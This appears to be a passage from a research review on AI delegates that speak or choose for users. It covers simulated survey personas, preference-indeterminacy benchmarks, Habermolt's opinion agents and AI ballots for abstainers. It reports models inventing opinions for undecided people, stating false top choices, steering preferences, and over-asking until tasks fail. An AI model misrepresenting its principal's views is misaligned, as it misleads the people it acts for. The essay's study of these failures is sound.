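The models were Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each persona contained a real person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

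Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people as among the real ones. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated people's answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but Bang and colleagues ran it on only one of the surveys. It also answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent.

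Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views lowered the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, which still left it 1.3 to 4.1 times as strong as among real people. Even with that instruction, Gemma gave the same answer for every persona when asked whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, also found that simulated people's beliefs were more coherent than real people's when they compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions. They filled gaps in the human data by multiple imputation, which replaces each missing answer with several plausible guesses. If they treated "don't know" as a missing answer, they also assigned opinions to undecided people, so the real public may be less coherent than their benchmark.

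Simulations can also understate partisanship. In Morris and colleagues' 2026 system, simulated Democrats and Republicans both came out too close to an even split. The system guessed each simulated person's party from census data and asked the model for probabilities, and either step could have reduced the difference between the parties. So a delegate might exaggerate or understate Joan's partisanship, depending on how its designers collect its answers.

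### Why more randomness doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to make the model less predictable, for instance by raising its "temperature", a setting that makes it choose unlikely answers more often. Simulated people then agree with their party less, but their own answers also become less consistent.

Suppose every answer has a stable part and a random part. If r is the test-retest reliability and c is the correlation between the stable parts of two different opinions, then the observed correlation between the two answers is r × c.

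Suppose the answers to two questions correlate at 0.2 among real people, whose reliability (r) is 0.7. Among simulated people, who are perfectly consistent (r = 1), the answers correlate at 0.4. Adding noise until r falls to 0.5 lowers this correlation to 0.2, as in the real data, but the simulated people now contradict themselves more often than real people do. Their correlation corrected for unreliability (c) is still 0.4, compared with 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, among real people.

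Bang and colleagues saw this trade-off in Qwen. They tried higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse, and invented life stories, but these personas reached only 33–59% of human reliability over ten days. They moved from one side of the scale to the other in 14.9–18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people. When the researchers forced the personas to be consistent, the excess correlation returned. In Gemma, by contrast, raising the temperature had little effect of any kind, and most personas changed sides less often than real people.

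This randomness is not doubt. An undecided Joan might consistently say "I don't know", while a noisy persona of her says "yes" on Monday and "no" on Thursday and sounds sure both times. A city official who saw only one of the persona's answers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

### Giving simulated people lasting quirks

Bang and colleagues' own method adds differences that stay with a persona instead of changing with each answer. It has four steps.

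1. Give each persona some random traits: a level of political engagement, a view of how important each of six values (such as tradition or security) is, and a set of departures from the party line on particular issues.
2. Ask the model each survey question and record the probability it gives to every possible answer.
3. Sharpen those probabilities, so that the persona nearly always gives its most likely answer.
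4. Adjust the results so that the totals match published survey figures, overall and within each party, while keeping the personas in the same order on each question.

The departures in step 1 depend on engagement. For each issue the method draws a number from a bell curve and compares it with thresholds that are lower for less engaged personas. The prompt then tells the model that the person is, say, "noticeably more liberal" on taxes than others who share her politics. The thresholds produce these proportions:

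| Engagement | Share of personas | Follows the party line on an issue | Differs somewhat | Differs noticeably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 35% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 40% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

Step 3 matters most for doubt. Suppose the model gives Joan's persona a 50% chance of "yes", 30% of "no" and 20% of a neutral answer. Bang and colleagues raise each probability to a power of about 6.7 and rescale, which gives roughly 97%, 3% and less than 1%. This is sensible if Joan has a firm view and the 50% reflected only the model's lack of information about her, but if it reflected real wavering on her part, the sharpening has removed it. The method treats both cases alike, so it loses the distinction between the delegate's uncertainty and the principal's.

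The new method, which gives personas lasting quirks, simulates a public fairly well. On the 14-question survey, two groups of real people differ by about 0.12 in the typical correlation between a pair of questions. Qwen's personas with lasting quirks differ from real people by about 0.18, with 95% of human reliability. Other personas that the researchers forced to be about as consistent differ by 0.23 to 0.27. With reliability held at 90% of the human level, the new method had the smallest error for both downloadable models on all three surveys, though its lead on the federal spending survey was small enough to be due to chance for both models.

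Several problems remain. The designers have to name each issue in advance, because a quirk about climate doesn't make a persona any less partisan about taxes. Gemma's personas were more stable than real people. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each quirk too uniformly to every question on the issue, and when the researchers matched its results to party-level figures, a simple instruction to be diverse did better. News stories on a topic also swayed the personas too much, moving their answers by 0.31 to 0.48 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.10 for real people. All three surveys were about American politics, where party matters a great deal.

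A more basic obstacle for a delegate is that the quirks are random. If the method makes Joan's persona noticeably more conservative on housing, the cause is a number drawn from a bell curve, not anything Joan has said. Bang and colleagues are open about this and aim only to reproduce a realistic public. A delegate would have to learn Joan's real quirks from her.

### Whether less engaged people waver more

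The method assumes that people who pay little attention to politics have unusual combinations of views but hold them steadily. Converse, by contrast, thought that many such people had no views and answered at random. If he was right, a delegate should often report that a less engaged principal has no opinion, but if Bang and colleagues are right, it should expect her to have one that doesn't follow from her party.

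In the ten-day survey, reliability was highest, at 0.75, for people who supported neither party. It fell to 0.68 for those who leaned towards one, 0.66 for weak supporters and 0.65 for strong ones. Converse's theory would predict the opposite order if people without a party are less engaged. But none of the surveys asked how interested people were in politics, and someone can follow it closely without liking either party. Ten days is also short enough for people to remember their earlier answers.

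The simulations add only a little evidence. Bang and colleagues tried making personas' consistency depend on their engagement, but the best version fitted the data slightly worse than giving every persona the same consistency. Linking quirks to engagement helped on some surveys and hurt on others. The idea that people hold idiosyncratic but stable views is therefore partly a design choice that happened to work, and it doesn't justify a delegate in assuming that a principal who ignores politics has an opinion on zoning.

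### The typical answer instead of Joan's

Suchecki and Florès also studied this lack of variety, asking how much of each answer a person's profile determines. Their personas had 31 attributes, including country, age, education, health and 21 personal values. They used a regression to predict answers from those attributes, for the real people and for both models.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
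|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective number of dimensions (at most 15) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Average share giving the most common answer | 30% | 47% | 46% |

The first two rows use a scale where 1 is the total variation in people's answers. The profile produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

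The third row gives the effective number of dimensions, which is lower when answers to different questions are more strongly correlated. For two questions with correlation c, it is 2/(1 + c²), which equals 2 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if one answer determines the other. Across all 15 questions, people's answers varied as if they reflected nearly ten separate opinions, and the models' answers as if they reflected about five.

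Noise in survey answers alone probably doesn't explain why people look less predictable than GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès calculated that a typical question would need a reliability of about 0.22 for noise to close the gap. Even answers given two years apart in Converse's panel had correlations of around 0.4.

Asking the model again didn't restore the missing variety. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

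The researchers also removed the three attributes that mattered most for each question, which roughly tests what a delegate does when it loses its best evidence. About half of the variation due to the profile disappeared, and the model relied on a few of the remaining attributes. An honest delegate might say that it could no longer tell, but the prompt did not allow that answer.

When asked how interested they were in politics, 20.1% of real people said "not at all", but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. Between 80% and 89% of the simulated people were "quite interested", compared with 33% of the real ones. People with no opinion tend to be less interested in politics, so a delegate that starts by assuming this much interest may also assume that Joan has thought about zoning when she never has.

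Simulated people can differ from real ones even when they are built from rich data about each person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built twins from people's answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 75%, but their answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

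The 75% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length, and random guessing scores 63%. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a twin that knew nothing about them and always chose the exact middle would also score 75%, even though it would describe people with strong views as neutral.

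Twins given answers to the 500 questions distinguished between people better than twins given only demographic facts, though they weren't significantly more accurate. The twins also did worse on political questions, and worse for people with less education or lower incomes. Since people with less education are more likely to have no opinion, twins may be least reliable for the principals whose doubt is most important to report.

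### Are the right people undecided?

Several teams, using different surveys and models, have found that simulated people's answers vary too little and are too coherent. Much less is known about whether a model can identify who is undecided on a given question. A model could match the overall rate of "don't know" and still assign that answer to the wrong people.

If exactly 29% of the 1,500 people in the Verasight survey, or 435, were unsure about zoning, a model could match that total by marking 435 people "don't know" at random. But it would identify only about 126 of the people who were really unsure. It would invent opinions for the other 309 and mark 309 people who had opinions as "don't know".

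To detect this, researchers have to keep "don't know" in the human data, offer it to the model and compare the answers person by person. Morris's first study had the data to do this for zoning, but the model never chose "don't know", so it identified none of the undecided people. The 2026 system allowed for doubt, but its simulated people were composites of census records and statistical guesses, so their answers couldn't be checked against those of real individuals.

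*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scores models in a way that would suit this task. It compares a model's probabilities for each person's answers with a baseline forecast based only on how often other respondents gave each answer. If "don't know" were included as an answer, the baseline probability of Joan giving it would be 29%. A model that gave every resident 29% would be right about the city as a whole but would not distinguish Joan from anyone else. To be useful as her delegate, it would have to give a higher figure for people who turn out to be unsure and a lower one for the rest.

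## Benchmark tests: agents that choose for users with incomplete preferences

A delegate that shops or makes bookings for Joan usually has some record of what she likes, and must work out whether it is enough to choose for her. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The results depend a good deal on how the question is worded in the prompt, and most of the "users" are language models following a script.

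### When the record doesn't settle the choice

Suppose Joan ranks four dishes, with pizza first, then sushi, burgers and jambalaya. Her delegate has to pick one of two set menus. If one has pizza and burgers and the other has sushi and jambalaya, the delegate can pick the first from her ranking alone, because she prefers pizza to sushi and burgers to jambalaya. But if the choice is between pizza with jambalaya and sushi with burgers, each menu is better in one of those comparisons. Joan could prefer either, depending on how much more she likes pizza than sushi.

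Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, call a question "determined" if the stated preferences settle it and "undetermined" if they don't. They tested four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 30 questions of each type, mostly about rankings of 50 to 200 items.

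They compared bundles like the set menus using complete, shortened, and tied rankings. On determined questions, accuracy was 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and ranking, and 85% in the twelfth. On undetermined questions, it was never above 20%, and it was zero in seven combinations. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "Can't decide" for the shortened and tied rankings.

The models nearly always chose the bundle that contained the single best item. Even when Hosseini and colleagues offered a choice between one highly ranked item and a bundle of lower-ranked ones, in some cases more than 20, all four models took the single item every time. A delegate with this habit would buy Joan one favourite novel rather than twenty that she likes slightly less.

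Going by the best item is defensible if the delegate says it is guessing, but at most 17% of the models' responses presented the rule as an assumption. Counting those responses as correct raises the highest score only to 23%.

The failure persists when ordinary English replaces the artificial format. In questions about a person choosing a meal, GPT-5.2 recognised none of 60 undetermined choices and GPT-OSS-120B recognised 2%, though both answered every matching determined question correctly. They did better, at 33% to 53%, when the question concerned an item missing from the ranking. So a delegate may notice missing information in Joan's record more easily than it notices that a complete record leaves her choice undetermined.

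These questions test the delegate's uncertainty, not the principal's, since Joan may know exactly which menu she wants. One prompt blurs this distinction by telling the model to answer "Can't decide" if "there is no preference". Hosseini and colleagues address the principal's own doubt by citing earlier work in which models failed to reproduce the indecision that people express about hard moral choices.

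The benchmark does include indifference, in the form of ties. Suppose Joan's second and third choices are tied and someone asks for her top two. Gemini broke ties like this every time, GPT-OSS-120B 90% of the time, Claude 50% and GPT-5.2 40%. Breaking a tie doesn't hurt Joan if the delegate is ordering dinner, but "her top two are pizza and sushi" is a false description of her tastes. The answers also changed with the wording. When the prompt went on to ask whether a particular tied item was in the top group, and allowed only yes or no, every model answered yes at least 90% of the time.

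### Committing too soon and giving up too soon

Often a delegate has scattered comparisons instead of a ranking. If Joan has chosen A over B and B over C, it can infer that she prefers A to C. If no such chain links two items, nothing follows about them, and her known preferences form what mathematicians call a partial order. (The small-improvement test could help show whether an unlinked pair reflects indifference or indecision, but only if the delegate can ask her.)

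Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked about linked pairs, which were nine steps apart, and unlinked ones. They then repeated the questions in multiple-choice form, with "not enough information" as one of the answers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs | Linked, with the extra option | Unlinked, with the extra option |
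|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Without the extra option, Claude named a winner for every unlinked pair. In 87% of these answers, it compared how many other items each item in the pair beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes made the same comparison or assumed the question contained a typo. In 40% of its unsupported answers, Gemini recognised that no chain linked the pair but picked a winner anyway.

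GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B made the opposite mistake. They found every three-step chain in the same data but few nine-step chains, and they labelled items incomparable when they couldn't find a chain. Their near-perfect scores on unlinked pairs are therefore poor evidence that they can recognise when a preference is really missing.

Adding a "not enough information" option makes a model more likely to withhold a choice, which is useful only if the model can identify the pairs where it should. Gemini apparently could already do this and needed only a way to report it. Claude had previously got the linked pairs right, but with the new option it chose "not enough information" for two-thirds of them. Its earlier perfect score may be partly due to the league-table method, since an item nine steps up a chain probably beats more items than the one at the bottom.

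Whether the option is worth adding for a model like Claude depends on how often the record falls short. If a share p of the questions is unanswerable, its accuracy is 1 − p without the option and p + 0.33(1 − p) with it. The option helps only when p is above about 40%. (The smaller changes in the table mean little. With 30 questions per cell, GPT-5.2's fall from 17% to 10% is two answers.)

Three of the four models rarely chose the same option when comparing bundles. A general warning not to assume an answer had more effect, but it replaced some errors with others. GPT-5.2 went from recognising none of the undetermined bundles to 80%, while its accuracy on determined ones fell from 100% to 43%. Worked examples helped some models a lot, but examples about bundles left Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B at zero on questions about items missing from the ranking. Letting the models write code didn't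 help with undetermined bundles, because their programs contained the same assumption.

### Gaps that make no difference

A delegate that stopped to ask about every gap in its information would be a nuisance. If Joan hasn't said whether she cares more about a balcony or a parking space, but the same flat is best either way, the delegate has no reason to ask. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule. The delegate lists every complete ranking that fits what the user has said, and finds the acceptable actions under each.

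- If some action is acceptable under all the rankings, take it.
- If every ranking allows some action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, ask about the preference that decides the matter.
- If the user's conditions rule out everything, propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

The rule also suits an undecided principal, as when one job offer scores highest at every price Joan might put on interesting work.

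Li and colleagues tested newer models on 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action and half for a question or a change of conditions. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of cases. It made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks that called for action, failing about 14% of those tasks and fewer than 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 22% and 4%, respectively.

These models mostly err by intervening unnecessarily, whereas the 2025 models mostly assumed too much. But the tasks differ, and Li and colleagues had the models choose from responses that included asking, so the prompt may explain part of the newer models' caution. Wording also affected results in this study. On a separate set of 540 matched pairs, Astra got both members of a pair right 77% of the time under the original instructions and 98% when the prompt spelled out what each type of answer had to contain.

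In a follow-up on 540 tasks that required a question or a change of conditions, Astra completed 99% after receiving a reply. This is good evidence that a current model can refer a question back and use the answer. However, in each preference task only one comparison was hidden from Astra, and it always had a clear answer, which an undecided Joan might not be able to give.

### Flexible users and preferences that appear late

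*ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, in which users have four kinds of preference:

- "Hard underspecified" preferences are firm, but the user doesn't mention them until asked, such as a shoe size.
- "Soft underspecified" preferences are flexible, so the user is somewhat less satisfied if the agent can't meet them.
- "Unachievable" preferences can't be met, and the user has a fallback, such as vanilla protein powder when strawberry isn't available.
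- "Triggered" preferences don't exist until the agent mentions something relevant. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them once the agent shows her a shoe that has them.

Flexible preferences are the closest thing in the benchmark to indifference, but they are still preferences. One customer would like her protein powder to be non-GMO and rates her satisfaction at 4 out of 10 if it isn't. An agent that took "I'm flexible" to mean "I don't mind" wouldn't try to get her something she values.

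The best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all the user's preferences in 29.1% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. This standard is strict because a shopping task had about five preferences on average and a trip about eleven. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of eleven preferences would meet them all only 31% of the time.

In shopping, agents scored 71% to 84% on firm preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, but only 9% to 30% on triggered ones. The scores on triggered preferences are rough because the shopping tasks contained only about 35 of them. In travel, triggered preferences were no harder than unachievable ones for most models.

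GPT-5.1 played the users, which adds another source of error. When an agent mentioned the feature that should have triggered a preference, the simulated user failed to reveal that preference in 22% of shopping checks and 25% of travel checks. The simulated user therefore probably caused some of the agents' apparent failures.

The benchmark's creators also tried making agents reason about their uncertainty. Before each step, an agent had to state whether it was unsure about any relevant preference. If it was, it had to message the user; if not, it had to act. This made little difference to the GPT and Claude models. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, asked so many questions that the share of trips it finished booking fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

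Two weaknesses in the instruction may explain this. It tells the agent to speak up whenever it is unsure about something relevant, even if the answer couldn't change the choice. And an agent can't say it is unsure about a preference that neither it nor the user has thought of. The other four models were from 2025, so newer ones may respond better to the same prompt.

### Questions the user can't answer yet

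Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark, CoShop, around users like the novice in their hiking-boot example, who could not answer a simple question. Each simulated shopper has a target item, based on something a real person bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of her preferences about it. In fashion, shoppers start out aware of an average of about 4 out of 37 preferences.

The agent has up to five turns to help the user become aware of more of her preferences. For most features, she needs example products or a technical explanation rather than just a question. Once she forms a preference, she keeps it. The agent then recommends five items, and she picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the target, so an agent can recommend the right sweater and still fail because she doesn't recognise it as the right one.

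The best scores were 56% for fashion, by GPT-5.2, and 46% for films and 20% for books, both by GPT-4.1 mini. The stronger models had more trouble drawing out preferences than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to draw them out.

The clearest evidence about clarifying questions comes from varying what users can answer without help. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases across the three kinds of product when shoppers could answer any question, but in only 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features. No model volunteered technical explanations, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked users to confirm what they had already said. Giving shoppers full descriptions of the example items raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%, so agents could improve by telling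 users more about the items they show.

The models date from 2025 and early 2026. The simulated shoppers are less realistic than the catalogue. Saracay and colleagues compared each shopper's past purchases with the whole catalogue to decide which features she could judge. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could say which author they wanted, and all 100 fashion shoppers needed one before they could say whether they wanted vegan clothing. Most real customers could answer both questions immediately, so the scores probably understate what a few good questions can achieve.

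The study of 25 real people that supports the model also handles indifference awkwardly. If a participant answered "I don't care" to a question about a sweater, the researchers counted this as a settled preference. But if the participant had asked for examples first, the researchers counted the same answer as a failure to form a preference. Some of these participants may have looked at the necklines and found that they didn't mind. A delegate should record that indifference as a finding, since it can now choose any neckline.

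### When help becomes steering

CoShop can't detect an agent that steers its users' preferences. The shopper forms the preference that matches her hidden target whichever sweaters the agent shows, so a biased selection of examples produces the same preference as a fair one. ACCORD even rewards a kind of sales talk, because its scoring counts a triggered preference whether or not the user ever forms it. An agent can therefore lose marks for not supplying carbon-fibre plates to a runner who never knew she wanted them.

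Real preferences are less fixed. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options and trade-offs in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this idea to writing tools, where someone may realise that she wants a warmer message only after seeing warmth offered as a setting. She may have wanted it all along, or seeing the setting may have created the preference.

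One test of whether an agent is helping Joan or steering her is whether a different, equally honest set of examples would have led her to a different preference. If she likes V-necks whichever sweaters she sees first, the examples have helped her learn what she likes, but if she likes whatever comes first, the agent has made the choice by deciding the order. A delegate can check this by varying the examples or by asking again a week later. These checks would be excessive for a sweater she can return, but not for the zoning rule.

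Even balanced clarifying questions have side effects. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before an AI assistant gave its recommendation, while the others got a recommendation straight away. The questions gave a benefit and a drawback for each option. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it fitted within a week. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task.

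People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, the assistant might ask whether a user wanted professional installation, follow her answer, and then recommend an installer who couldn't come within the week. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust wouldn't have revealed the problem.

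The recommendations for this group were also based on their answers, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the personal fit. In practice the two occur together. A delegate that has referred a question back to Joan therefore shouldn't treat her quick "yes, fine" as proof that it got everything right. It can make its proposal easier to check by showing it beside the conditions she gave at the start, including those it didn't ask about.

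## Voting and deliberation: when AI representatives supply missing opinions

Suppose 100 people each have an AI delegate and the group votes on a plan. Thirty people favour it, 25 oppose it and 45 are undecided. If the undecided abstain, the plan passes by 30 to 25. But suppose the ballot allows only "yes" or "no", and all the delegates run on the same language model, which tends to choose "no" when it has little information. The delegates cast 36 of the undecided people's votes as "no" and 9 as "yes". The plan now fails by 61 to 39, which looks like a clear defeat, although only a quarter of the group opposes it.

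A much weaker lean would be enough to defeat the plan. If a share q of the undecided end up on the "no" side, the plan fails when 25 + 45q > 30 + 45(1 − q), or when q is above 5/9 (about 56%).

Independent errors do less damage than a shared lean. If each undecided person's delegate flipped its own coin, the plan would fail about 19% of the time and tie another 9%. In a city of 100,000 people with the same shares, coin flips would typically move the margin by a couple of hundred votes and would almost never overturn a lead of 5,000. The effect of the shared lean grows in proportion to the electorate, so it would turn that lead into a deficit of 22,000.

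Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a mathematical model of how such a default takes over. A delegate starts with a general idea μ of what people want. If its principal's view is θ, and she has told the delegate enough to give that view a weight λ between 0 and 1, the delegate will on average report

λθ + (1 − λ)μ.

If a person tells her delegate nothing, λ is zero and the delegate reports the default, μ, as does every other uninformed delegate. Explaining one's views takes effort, so in the model people whose views are close to μ don't do it. The model also assumes that everyone has a true view, θ, but an undecided person doesn't have one. She also has little reason to brief her delegate, so the default would probably affect undecided people most.

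### The outcome her own vote would have produced

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) say a delegate represents a person if the group's decision is the same as it would have been had she taken part herself. They find exact imitation too strict as an alternative test, because some features of what people say, such as their style, don't affect the decision. They also find it too lax, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

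This definition permits a delegate to misreport doubt whenever the doubt doesn't affect the outcome, as with Joan's invented "yes" on zoning. But Jarrett and colleagues also allow for replacing several participants at once. The 45 delegates in the opening example don't meet the definition as a group, because they reverse the result.

The voting procedure also matters. Suppose a vote is valid only if at least 60 people take part, and 59 already have. If Joan's delegate then invents a "no" for her, the vote becomes valid when it otherwise would not have been. A delegate that passes under a simple majority may therefore fail under a rule that requires a minimum turnout. Jarrett and colleagues allow for this by measuring the largest discrepancy across a class of procedures, so the test result depends on which procedures the tester includes.

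Their framework also gives each participant a single payoff for every outcome, so it assumes complete preferences. Representing an undecided Joan would require the set of utility functions described earlier, and her delegate would be judged under each of them.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether models can learn this role, using data from groups of three to five people in Britain. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique, and the model revised the draft. The researchers fine-tuned language models on what people had written and concluded that it was feasible to train models to stand in for individuals.

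People can write in free text that they are torn, and a model trained on their words can learn to do the same. But the questions came from a set of 5,645 from which the researchers had removed uncontentious ones by hand, and the participants had signed up to give opinions. So the training data may well contain less doubt than a delegate would find among the general public.

### Habermolt's interviews and opinions

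Habermolt, a website built by Low and colleagues, had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations when they described it in May 2026. An agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text document, its memory, which it uses in every discussion. It looks for new discussions as often as the user chooses, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. If the user sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews her on the topic.

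The agent can admit that it doesn't know enough when it decides whether to join, and again when it writes the opinion. If the user's profile gives no clear signal, the agent is instructed to write "I don't have a clear position on this". That is better than making up a view, but the sentence is in the user's voice, so a user with firm views on a subject that never came up in the interview will appear to have none.

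The instructions don't let the agent express ambivalence. It must open with a clear claim, avoid phrases like "however" and "on the other hand", and never present both sides, because it represents one person and "not a panel discussion". These rules were meant to stop agents from writing bland, balanced summaries, which makes sense when the user has taken a side. But if Joan is torn over zoning, she holds both views, so the agent would have to leave one out or say that she has no clear position, and either would misrepresent her.

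Low and colleagues looked at 15 user requests to rewrite an agent's opinion and found users softening absolute claims, for instance from "always" to "generally", or adding a second position that the agent had left out. About half of these requests followed an email that pointed users to their agents' riskiest statements, so they don't show how common such errors are.

Low and colleagues also measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, using a score that rises with similarity. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of those agents had substantial memories of their users. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems,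 presumably with a wider range of models, were no more varied (0.747). Opinions from agents with longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike.

This resembles the uniformity of simulated survey respondents, and the researchers suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a topic. The evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, people who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views, and similar opinions may reflect real agreement among users. The study also didn't compare the unsupervised opinions with what the users themselves would have said.

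Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. Each week the site emails users the action that an AI judge rates most likely to misrepresent them. The judge compares the action with the agent's memory, so it may miss an invented opinion on a subject absent from that memory. Correcting the memory changes what the agent says in future but leaves its earlier opinions in place. The lack of revisions from the other 83 users is therefore weak evidence that they approved. Low and Duys add that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for her.

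### Rankings with no blanks

Once the opinions are in, any agent can propose a consensus statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which counts, for each pair of statements, how many agents rank one above the other. If one statement beats each of the others in these contests, it wins. (The method has further rules for cases where none does.)

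Habermolt requires complete rankings, so an agent that has just written that its user has no clear position must still rank every statement from best to worst. The agent is also instructed to rank vague statements low, so a cautious statement that would suit an unsure user ends up lower on her ballot.

When someone adds a statement later, the site puts it at the median of each existing ranking until the agent next checks in. Suppose Joan's agent has ranked four statements A, B, C, D, and someone adds E. Her ballot becomes A, B, E, C, D, which records that she prefers A and B to E, and E to C and D, though neither she nor her agent has considered E. The middle, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position, avoids placing E at the top or bottom, but recording that Joan has no view on E would require leaving it out of all four comparisons.

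These automatic preferences can affect the result. Say that three equal camps have ranked three statements:

| | Before E | After E enters at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | A, B, C | A, E, B, C |
| Second camp | B, C, A | B, E, C, A |
| Third camp | C, A, B | C, E, A, B |

Each old statement ranks above E in only one camp, so E beats each of them two to one. E wins before any of these agents has considered it, and stays ahead until they update their rankings. This is an extreme case, and the advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

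The Schulze method doesn't need complete rankings. It uses counts for pairs of statements, so the site could leave E out of an agent's comparisons until the agent has assessed it, and require a minimum number of assessments before E can win.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. Two AI judges rated the site's own method the most representative, using each agent's profile of its user and the opinion the agent had written for her. If that opinion came from the model's default, a statement could score well by matching the default.

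### AI ballots for people who stay away

In Habermolt, people at least chose to have an agent. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, asked what would happen if AI cast ballots for citizens who abstain. The latest version of the study includes models run between April and August 2025.

Majumdar and colleagues used a real vote from 2023 in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose local projects for the town to fund. Each voter spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects. According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people voted, or about 12%. The abstention experiment used 252 voters who had also completed surveys before and after the vote. From these, the researchers selected people who resembled typical abstainers in having little political engagement, weak digital skills or low trust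 in institutions. They then deleted some of these people's ballots and had a language model write replacements from their survey answers, such as their age, political views and preferred kinds of project.

They measured how much of the damage the AI ballots repaired. If C is the match between a set of winning projects and the winners under full turnout, then

recovery = (C with AI ballots − C without them) / (1 − C without them).

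For example, if the missing ballots reduce the match to 80% and AI ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

The "equal shares" voting method divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects she supported. Under this method, recovery in the group with low engagement was up to 50% higher with 94 AI ballots for 126 missing voters than with AI ballots for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that AI ballots for likely abstainers correct a "representation deficit", whereas those for random voters mainly remove noise.

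That conclusion rests on how the changes were split between restoring rightful winners and removing wrongful ones. For likely abstainers, AI ballots restored an average of 1.66 rightful winners and removed 1.0 wrongful ones. For random voters, they restored 1.89 and removed 2.27. So AI ballots didn't restore more rightful winners for likely abstainers than for random voters.

The AI ballots also matched individual people's ballots poorly. In the Aarau vote, they scored an average of 5.68% on a measure of whether the AI preferred the same project in each pair, while the winning projects matched at about 70% under equal shares and a similar method. The stability of the winners comes partly from the voting method. Under equal shares, 84% of the winners still won even when 80% of voters were missing and nobody replaced them.

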